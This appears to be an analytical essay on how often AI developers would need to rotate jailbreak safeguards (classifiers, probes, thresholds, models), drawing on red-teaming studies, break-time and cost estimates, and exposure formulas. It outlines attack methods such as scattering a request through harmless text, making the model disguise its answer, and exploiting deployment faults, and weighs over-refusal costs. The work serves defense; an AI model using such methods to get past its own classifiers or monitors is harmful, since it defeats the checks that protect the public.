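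Changing a threshold is just as quick. A classifier gives each conversation a score and blocks it if the score is above the threshold. A jailbreak that scores 0.3 gets through if the threshold is 0.5 or 0.4, but not if it is 0.2. A developer who rotates evenly among these three settings blocks the jailbreak a third of the time, while one who stays at 0.2 always blocks it. Every jailbreak that passes the strictest setting passes the others too, so the only benefit of the looser settings is that the system wrongly refuses fewer ordinary requests.

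A stack with two classifiers has more useful options. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier checks prompts and another checks responses. Anthropic could be strict on prompts and lenient on responses one day and do the opposite the next, and a jailbreak that passes one setting might fail the other. Finding such settings requires no training. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds on stored conversations and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrong refusals. On one set of ordinary conversations, for example, the refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than that of a model without classifiers.

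### Replacing the classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. A language model writes example prompts and responses for each rule. Software then produces variations, such as translations and paraphrases, and adds automatically generated attacks. The classifiers learn from these examples to tell harmful content from harmless. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules and repeats the process.

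There is some evidence that a retrained classifier stops old jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that red-teamers had used against early classifiers and replayed them against several systems. A model with refusal training alone gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them, and the early classifiers cut this to 0.5%. Later classifiers, which Anthropic trained with a better method, let through fewer still, so at least some prompts that had beaten the old classifiers failed against the new ones. Sharma and colleagues note, however, that nobody had designed these prompts to beat the later system.

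Linear probes take the least work to replace. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe training them as extremely efficient, and they test several variants at once. Probes also add almost no computation, because the guarded model has already computed the activations. For an example model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. But a probe fits only the model whose activations it was trained on, so replacing the model means training a new probe.

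Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different classifiers scored about 7,000 stored red-team conversations. Two separate classifiers ranked the conversations more similarly than a probe and a separate classifier did, although all three were trained on similar data. A jailbreak that gets past one separate classifier is therefore more likely to get past another than a probe. Retraining the same kind of classifier on the same data may change its weak points very little.

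Using both a probe and a separate classifier on every request is better than alternating between them. In the following calculation, each of two classifiers misses 10% of jailbreaks, independently of the other, and wrongly refuses 0.1% of ordinary requests.

| Arrangement | Jailbreaks that work at least some of the time | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two classifiers, alternating | 19% | 0.1% |
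| Two classifiers, both checking every request | 1% | 0.2% |

Alternating between two classifiers helps an attacker who needs only one success, as with the pools of operating systems that Okhravi and colleagues tested. Anthropic's newest system instead averages the two classifiers' scores. On the stored conversations, the averaged score let through fewer jailbreaks than either classifier alone, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary requests.

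A developer with several classifiers should therefore run as many of them at once as is practical. But a jailbreak that gets past all of them will keep working until the developer changes at least one.

### Replacing the model or restricting the account

Refusal training adds little to the cost of each response, but Xu and colleagues point out that each model must be trained separately, which takes substantial computing power, expertise and data. A developer can't retrain a model every week just to rotate its safeguards, but releasing a new model achieves much of the same effect.

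OpenAI's figures for two successive models give an idea of the size of the effect. On its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so 41% got past the older model and 8.5% got past the newer one. If both models faced the same requests, at most 21% (8.5/41) of those that got past the older model could also have got past the newer one. This is a large reduction, but an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak that still works.

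OpenAI also changes the safeguards for particular accounts. According to its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI has trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A flagged attacker then faces a different configuration from the one they have been studying, while other users notice no change. The attacker's jailbreak may still work from a new account, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open one and how quickly OpenAI flags it.

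### How long a universal jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It counts an attack as successful if the attack reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. In two biological misuse tests on systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and over 7 hours to jailbreak the second. The expert used a publicly known weakness in the first test but had to develop a new jailbreak in the second.

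Break times depend heavily on the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the Institute, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The developer's effort also matters. Some recent systems still fail against simple, widely available jailbreaks, and the Institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

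Anthropic has published more detailed results for four systems that protect against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers up to $35,000 for a way to get answers to eight such questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk break if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The table lists the newest system first, and its refusal rates are for real users' traffic.

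| System | Red-team queries | High-risk breaks | Time that successful red-teamers reported | Requests refused | Computing cost, last generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production version: a probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours | 0.050% | 3.5 |
| Two stages: a small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average | 0.036% | 28 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the attack that answered all eight questions | 0.038% | 150 |
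| Last generation: separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four attacks that answered all eight | 0.073% | 100 |

The production version has the fewest breaks per query, but this is weak evidence that it is the hardest to break. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, red-teamers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one break in 198,000 queries. Even if it were as vulnerable as the last generation, the chance would have been 12%. Anthropic also changed the test for the two newer systems, replacing four of the eight questions and giving red-teamers sample questions with grading guides, which probably made their work more efficient.

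The 30 hours for the production version is the time that one successful person reported, not the mean time to a break. All the red-teamers together spent about 1,736 hours. If attack times are exponential and everyone is equally skilled, the best estimate of the mean is the total time divided by the number of breaks. There was only one break, so the estimate is 1,736 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 300 to nearly 70,000 hours.

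Red-teamers differ in skill, however, and a developer has to worry about the best ones. No participant in the two-stage test found an attack that got full answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. An average over hundreds of paid volunteers is therefore a poor guide to how long a skilled team would take.

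The earlier test by Sharma and colleagues shows how much the result depends on what counts as a break. About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get an early system to answer ten questions, with up to $15,000 for a successful report. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine reports answered more than six with that much detail, but none answered more than five in full detail. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading system rather than the safeguards, so some of the partial successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

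Getting past the safeguards can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. In the earlier models' terms, the loss rate L can be lower for a jailbroken model than for one without safeguards, and it differs between jailbreaks.

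Red-teamers sent between 53,000 and 198,000 queries for each high-risk break, counting everyone's failed attempts. They had permission to attack, but a real attacker could lose their accounts after a small fraction of that many queries, before finding anything. Account monitoring may therefore make real attacks take much longer than the measured times, although an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts or practice on another model.

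### What a new configuration costs

The newest safeguards take little compute to run. Sharma and colleagues' later classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed for each response. If Cunningham and colleagues' last-generation system adds about the same amount, their production version adds less than 1%. In that case, most of the switching cost comes from developing and testing the next configuration rather than operating it.

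Wrong refusals are a larger concern, because a secure configuration can still be unusable. The early system that resisted 4,720 hours of red-teaming refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later one, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure with the 0.05% of their production version, but their own implementation of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the newest design.

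A developer can measure the refusal rate quickly on a busy service. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three refusals, but 200,000 would contain about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Anthropic measured the rate for its production version using a month of real traffic.

Measuring resistance to attack takes much longer. If testers take 100 hours on average to find a break and attack times are exponentially distributed, they need about 300 hours for a 95% chance of finding one. A developer checking whether a new configuration will last 100 hours must therefore test it for longer than an attacker would typically need to break it. Repeating the 1,736 hours of red-teaming for each new configuration would take one full-time tester 43 weeks.

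Automated tests reduce the human effort but need a lot of hardware. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks. Repeating this for a new configuration every week would keep about 4,200 A100s running continuously. A developer could run a much smaller search for a minor change, but it would then know less about the configuration it deploys.

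Each change can also introduce a new fault. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, an error in the deployment software let red-teamers see up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error. Cunningham and colleagues found similar faults and recommend end-to-end testing. The models of moving-target defense do not include this risk. If one change in a hundred opened a gap that took a week to find, a developer who changed the stack daily would open three or four such gaps a year.

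### Updating after each attack

Developers update their safeguards when they learn of a jailbreak. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes the safeguards to stop it, and tests them again. It also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier tests so that old weaknesses don't return unnoticed.

Hu and Hooi automate this process for a single model. Their system starts with no rules, and handles each request in five steps:

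1. A language model labels the request as harmless, as a known type of attack or as something else.
2. The system looks up at most two rules that fit the label.
3. It decides whether to answer, refuse gently or refuse outright.
4. The model writes a response according to that decision.
5. A judge rates the harmfulness of the response from 1 to 10. At 7 or above, the system writes a new rule, provided that it had not labeled the request harmless.

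Each rule describes the form of an attack rather than its subject, so one rule can stop the same technique when someone uses it for a different request. The system needs no retraining. In one experiment, attacks arrived in batches of 20, and after the first batch the success rate fell close to zero for all four families. Across all 12 combinations of attack and model, the average success rate was about 1%, compared with 29% without a defense.

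To achieve this speed, the system makes about three times as many model calls and takes 43% longer to respond. It also wrongly refuses more harmless requests after learning rules. In Hu and Hooi's test on safe requests that superficially look dangerous, wrong refusals rose from 3.6% with no rules to 9.6% after the system had met all four attack families. This contradicts their abstract, which says that the system does not refuse more harmless requests as rules accumulate. They attribute the increase to mistakes in labeling requests, not to the number of rules.

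The experiment also favors the defender, because each stream repeats one family of attacks. A real attacker would change technique once the first stopped working. Hu and Hooi state that their defense withstands an attack designed to avoid triggering the rules, but they report no success rates for that attack. The system also learns only from attacks it detects, so if it labels a jailbreak harmless, it never writes a rule against it and the jailbreak can keep working indefinitely.

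Scheduled changes could help with jailbreaks that nobody reports. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret can use it until some change happens to break it, which may take a long time if the developer waits for a report before changing anything. But returning to an older configuration would restore weaknesses that have already been fixed, unless the developer applies every fix to every configuration it keeps. Doing so takes more work and makes the configurations more alike.

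Researchers have proposed moving-target defenses for language models since at least *Jailbreaker in Jail* (2023). But Anthropic's two papers and the UK AI Security Institute's report don't give break times for a deployed stack that changes on a schedule when attackers know that it does. Hu and Hooi's system changes during the attack, but only after it detects a successful attempt. Estimating the effect of rotation on a real stack therefore requires combining break times for individual systems with an assumption about how many jailbreaks still work after each change.

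## How often a safeguard stack would need rotating

Suppose a developer wants attackers to have a working universal jailbreak no more than 10% of the time. If the time to find one is exponentially distributed with mean B, and each new safeguard stack makes every existing jailbreak useless, the developer has to replace the stack about every 0.21B. From here on, the intervals, exposed shares and costs are calculated from the earlier formulas unless a source is named.

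| Mean break time B | Where the figure comes from | Interval for 10% exposure | Interval for 1% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | the UK AI Security Institute's expert | 1.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| 30 hours | the one red-teamer who broke Anthropic's production classifiers | 6.4 hours | 36 minutes |
| 30 days | ten full-time attackers as skilled as Anthropic's average red-teamer | 6.4 days | 14 hours |

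The first two rows use one successful person's time as the mean, which is a guess. The third uses all 1,736 hours of red-teaming that Anthropic needed for a single break. Ten people working 40 hours a week would take about 30 days to reach that total. A developer would need 16 new stacks a day under the first row's assumptions and about 57 a year under the third's.

### Expert hours and calendar time

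The red-teaming figures are in hours of work, so they must be converted to calendar time to set a rotation schedule. At 1,736 hours per break, one person working ten hours a week would need more than three years. A hundred people working full time would need three days, and the developer would then have to replace the stack every 16 hours.

If one attacker takes an average time B to break the stack, N independent attackers with the same constant chance of success per hour will find the first break after B/N on average. If they share results, all of them can use that break.

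Real groups of attackers gain less than this because many of them try the same published tricks, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its expert did. The gain is also smaller if an attack has stages. If an attack has two equal stages and a hundred attackers share only finished jailbreaks, the first break comes after about a fifteenth of B instead of a hundredth.

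For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 76 universal jailbreaks from a website where users posted and voted on prompts during 2023. That is about one every four days over ten months, although the models of the time had much weaker safeguards.

Money is a better measure than hours for attacks that software generates. The nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker spending $100 a day would therefore break Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2.8 days on average, and its developer would need a new stack every 14 hours. The test gives no average for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because the same search found no universal jailbreak on either,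 at a cost of over $14,200.

B also depends on what the developer counts as a break. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after Anthropic released it in June 2026, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. B was very short if the claimed jailbreak counts, but the episode provides little evidence about B if only a universal jailbreak does.

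### Rotating stored stacks

The cheapest policy is to keep several finished stacks and switch between them. As with stored databases, this only divides the attacker's time among them. If four stacks each take an average of 30 days to break and attackers keep their jailbreaks, the exposed share passes 10% after 13 days and 50% after 83 days, however often the developer switches. With a single stack, it passes those levels after 3 and 21 days.

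Attackers can't install a hosted model's idle stacks and study them on their own machines, which is an advantage over public server software. The calculation assumes that a jailbreak for one stack never works on another, but stacks trained on similar data probably share weaknesses. Running all four at once is usually better than rotating them.

### Deploying new classifiers on a schedule

Lasting protection requires new stacks. Piet and colleagues show that frequent retraining is technically feasible, at least for a small classifier. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to detect jailbreak prompts, using one month of data, and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A copy retrained every week missed 0.3% over the whole period and flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. In the last month, retraining monthly worked as well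 as retraining weekly.

This result doesn't settle how often to rotate, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers are unaware of the detector or don't try to evade it. The rise in misses therefore reflects changes in which jailbreaks are popular, and these happen more slowly than a determined search for a weakness. The retrained detector also caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from its training data.

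Retraining may not remove an unknown jailbreak. The weekly version trains on its own earlier decisions to avoid paying people to label prompts, so a jailbreak it mistakes for an ordinary prompt enters the next training set labeled harmless. A developer who wants scheduled updates to break unknown jailbreaks would have to change the data or the design each time, which takes more work than repeating the same training.

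### Updating after a detected break

The third policy is to leave the stack alone until somebody finds a break. Let d be the delay from the break to the fix, including the time needed to notice it. Each cycle then has B days without a working jailbreak, on average, followed by d days with one, so

exposed share = d/(B + d).

With B = 30 days and a delay of d = 3 days, the exposed share is 3/33, or 9%, with one update every 33 days. Scheduled updates would have to come every 5.8 days to achieve the same share. To keep the exposed share at or below 10%, the delay can be at most B/9, which is 3.3 days if B is 30 days and 47 minutes if B is 7 hours.

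If an update costs m and each day of compromise costs L, updating after each break costs (m + Ld)/(B + d) per day. This equals the cost of the best fixed schedule, which updates every τ days, when d = τ. So if the developer detects every break and both kinds of update cost the same, waiting for a break is cheaper whenever the fix takes less than τ days to arrive.

For example, if one update is equivalent to 14 hours of compromise, the schedule with the lowest total loss is to update every 6.4 days. That loss is equivalent to 0.19 days of compromise per day, compared with 0.11 for fixing each break within three days. The two policies would be equal if each fix took 6.4 days.

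A fix can work well with very little data. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a defense one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variations for each strategy, and the team used them to retrain a classifier that checks prompts. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the classifier had not seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Without the variations, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with them.

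These experiments measure how well the fix works but not d. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize harmful answers after sending them, and they point out that a quick response also depends on efficient testing and deployment.

A real case took much longer than three days. Amazon found that Fable 5 would look for security flaws if a user simply asked it to fix some code, and the US government responded with an export restriction. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the model was unavailable for three weeks. Because of the restriction, those three weeks are a poor measure of how long Anthropic needed to train and test a new classifier. But if every fix took three weeks and B were 30 days, the developer would spend 41% of the time exposed or offline.

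### What happens when the assumptions change

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting point is a mean break time of 30 days, with an update either every 6.4 days or three days after each break.

| Assumption changed | Exposed share with scheduled updates | Exposed share with updates after detected breaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% |
| Each update has a 50% chance of leaving a jailbreak working | 25% | 17%, if the developer tries again every three days |
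| One jailbreak in ten survives every routine update | rises to 100%, after 11 months on average | 9%, if a specific fix is possible |
| One break in ten goes undetected | 10% | rises to 100%, after 11 months on average |
| The attack has two equal stages, and an update sends the attacker back to the start | 2.5% | 9% |
| One answer does all the harm | 95% chance of a break within 90 days | 95% chance of a break within 90 days |

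Jailbreaks that survive routine updates undermine scheduled rotation the most. If a jailbreak survives each update by chance, the developer can compensate by updating more often, such as every 2.2 days if the chance of survival is 50%. This doesn't work if some jailbreaks survive every update, because attackers will eventually find one and keep using it.

Some attacks could plausibly survive every update if the updates keep the same design. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack on Anthropic's last-generation system, which checked prompts and responses separately. One scattered fragments of the request through harmless text, and the other made the model disguise its answer. Retraining either classifier might have blocked particular wordings, but each would still have checked only part of the conversation. Only the later classifier, which reads prompts and responses together,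 addressed this weakness.

Attackers can also repair an old jailbreak instead of starting again. If they need 6 days rather than 30 to adapt it to the new stack, and the developer takes 3 days to fix it, the developer is exposed for a third of the time. Peng and colleagues provide the nearest measurement of this. They tested altered attacks, and the retrained classifier stopped most of them. However, they warn that attackers who know how the fixes are made might design new attacks around them.

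The case for scheduled updates is strongest when attacks happen in stages. If B is 30 days and the attacker needs two stages of 15 days each, updating weekly delays the first break to 85 days and updating daily delays it to 470 days, provided that each update erases the attacker's unfinished work. A developer who updates only after a break gets no such delay. It is uncertain how often jailbreaking works like this. An attacker who has mapped which phrases trigger a classifier may have to map them again after retraining, but their knowledge of the underlying model remains useful.

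When a single answer is enough to cause the harm, neither policy helps against a memoryless attack, because updates don't delay the first break. Peng and colleagues also consider rapid response inadequate by itself here, and more suitable when misuse requires long interaction with the model. If an attacker needs 30 days of help with a project and the jailbreak works only 9% of the time, the project takes about 11 months, and the many interruptions give the developer more chances to find the account.

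A developer worried about single answers therefore has to increase B, either by strengthening the classifiers or by making it harder for attackers to keep their accounts while they search. Frequent updates would still help against a staged attack, reducing the chance of a break within 90 days from 98% with no updates to 66% with weekly updates and 17% with daily updates.

### Breaks that nobody detects

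The main advantage of scheduled updates over waiting for a break is that the defender doesn't have to detect the break. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) cites a result that resetting at fixed intervals is a best response to an attacker who strikes immediately after every reset. The result applies to a version of FlipIt in which the defender gets no feedback and the attacker learns of each reset immediately.

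Developers do get some feedback. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that takes each prompt that produced a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. The monitor caught 96% of the jailbreaks in their data that produced harmful answers. On the two unfamiliar automated attacks, it caught 51% and 79%, far more than the retrained detector did.

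If the monitor misses a jailbreak once, it may catch it when somebody uses it again, but it will miss some jailbreaks every time. The monitor also flags 1% of harmless prompts, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day. People can't check that many in detail, so they could take a long time to get to a real jailbreak.

A developer can combine the two policies. In the next table, 10% of breaks go undetected, the others last three days, and every scheduled update removes all existing jailbreaks.

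| Scheduled updates, besides fixes for detected breaks | Exposed share | Updates a year, including fixes |
|---|---|---|
| none | rises to 100%, after 11 months on average | about 11 at first |
| every 90 days | 20% | 13 |
| every 30 days | 12% | 22 |

Scheduled updates alone would have to come every 8 days, or about 47 times a year, to keep the exposed share at 12%. Monthly updates combined with quick fixes achieve the same share with less than half as many changes. If the developer detected no breaks, the monthly schedule would leave it exposed 37% of the time.

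### Stockpiles and resale

Regular updates might also make jailbreaks harder to sell, since a buyer will pay less for one that may stop working within a week. FAR.AI's figures are for finding jailbreaks rather than buying them, but they give an idea of the effect. If Google replaced Gemini's safeguards every week and every old jailbreak failed, an attacker who wanted access all year would need to spend about $14,500 on searches instead of $278. The larger figure is roughly what FAR.AI spent on a search that failed against the stronger models.

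The real increase would probably be smaller. FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a seller with that many needs only one to survive each update. The developer is also more likely to notice a jailbreak that is widely sold, so fixes made after detection already stop popular jailbreaks from working as long. Scheduled updates matter more against an attacker who uses a jailbreak privately and rarely.

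A buyer can also switch to another company's model, a problem that FAR.AI stresses and that rotation by one developer does not address. For the two weaker models, the first step would be to block the published techniques that other models already stop. That would raise B, which would make any rotation schedule less demanding.

### Which parts can be replaced in time

The next table compares the required intervals with the earlier estimates of how long each part takes to replace. It leaves out full red-teaming.

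| Part | Every 1.5 hours | Every 6.4 days | Within 3 days of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, thresholds, account limits | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear probe | unlikely | yes | yes |
| Small separate classifier | no | probably | probably |
| Large separate classifier | no | doubtful | doubtful |
| Refusal training | no | no | no |

A developer could change some parts of the stack every 1.5 hours, but a known jailbreak usually still works after those changes, so no realistic rotation schedule can protect a system that attackers break in 7 hours of calendar time. At B = 30 days, developers can change probes and small classifiers quickly enough, but nobody has published the share of jailbreaks that survive a new probe. Refusal training is too slow in every case, which is why Piet and colleagues put their detector in a separate model.

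Testing is harder to speed up than training. Testers need about 3B of work for a 95% chance of finding a break, while attackers can do only 0.21B between weekly updates. Testers would therefore have to put in 14 times as many hours as the attackers, or about 140 full-time people against a team of ten. Updating every 33 days would lower the ratio to just under three. Even with automated searches, most stacks deployed on a weekly schedule would go out before anyone had time to attack them properly.

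### What users lose

New safeguards also tend to block more harmless requests, at least at first. In a post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of these errors while the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

This is partly deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" that blocks requests unless they look very clearly safe, and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It launched the model's biology classifier, which sent blocked requests to a less capable model, in the same way. Anthropic says it expected many wrong refusals in the near term and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. With a new stack every 6.4 days, a developer would have little time to reduce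 such errors before the next change.

In tests by Peng and colleagues, every method of responding to jailbreaks increased refusals of harmless requests, but retraining the classifier increased them only slightly. However, retraining can make detection worse. In one experiment, Piet and colleagues started with one week of labeled data instead of a month and retrained a detector on its own decisions. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 96.3% when retrained every two months, compared with 98.0% when never retrained. All three figures allow 1% of harmless prompts to be flagged.

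Whether an update is worth these costs depends on how much harm a jailbreak adds. A new stack is worthwhile only if it costs less than B days of compromise, the same limit as m < L/λ for a server. Techzine reports that the prompt that worked on Fable 5 also led less capable models, including the openly available Kimi K2.7, to the same security holes. If so, the bypass gave attackers little that they could not get elsewhere, and even an inexpensive update could have cost more than the harm it prevented. A much more expensive update would be justified if a jailbreak unlocked bioweapon help that no other model could give.
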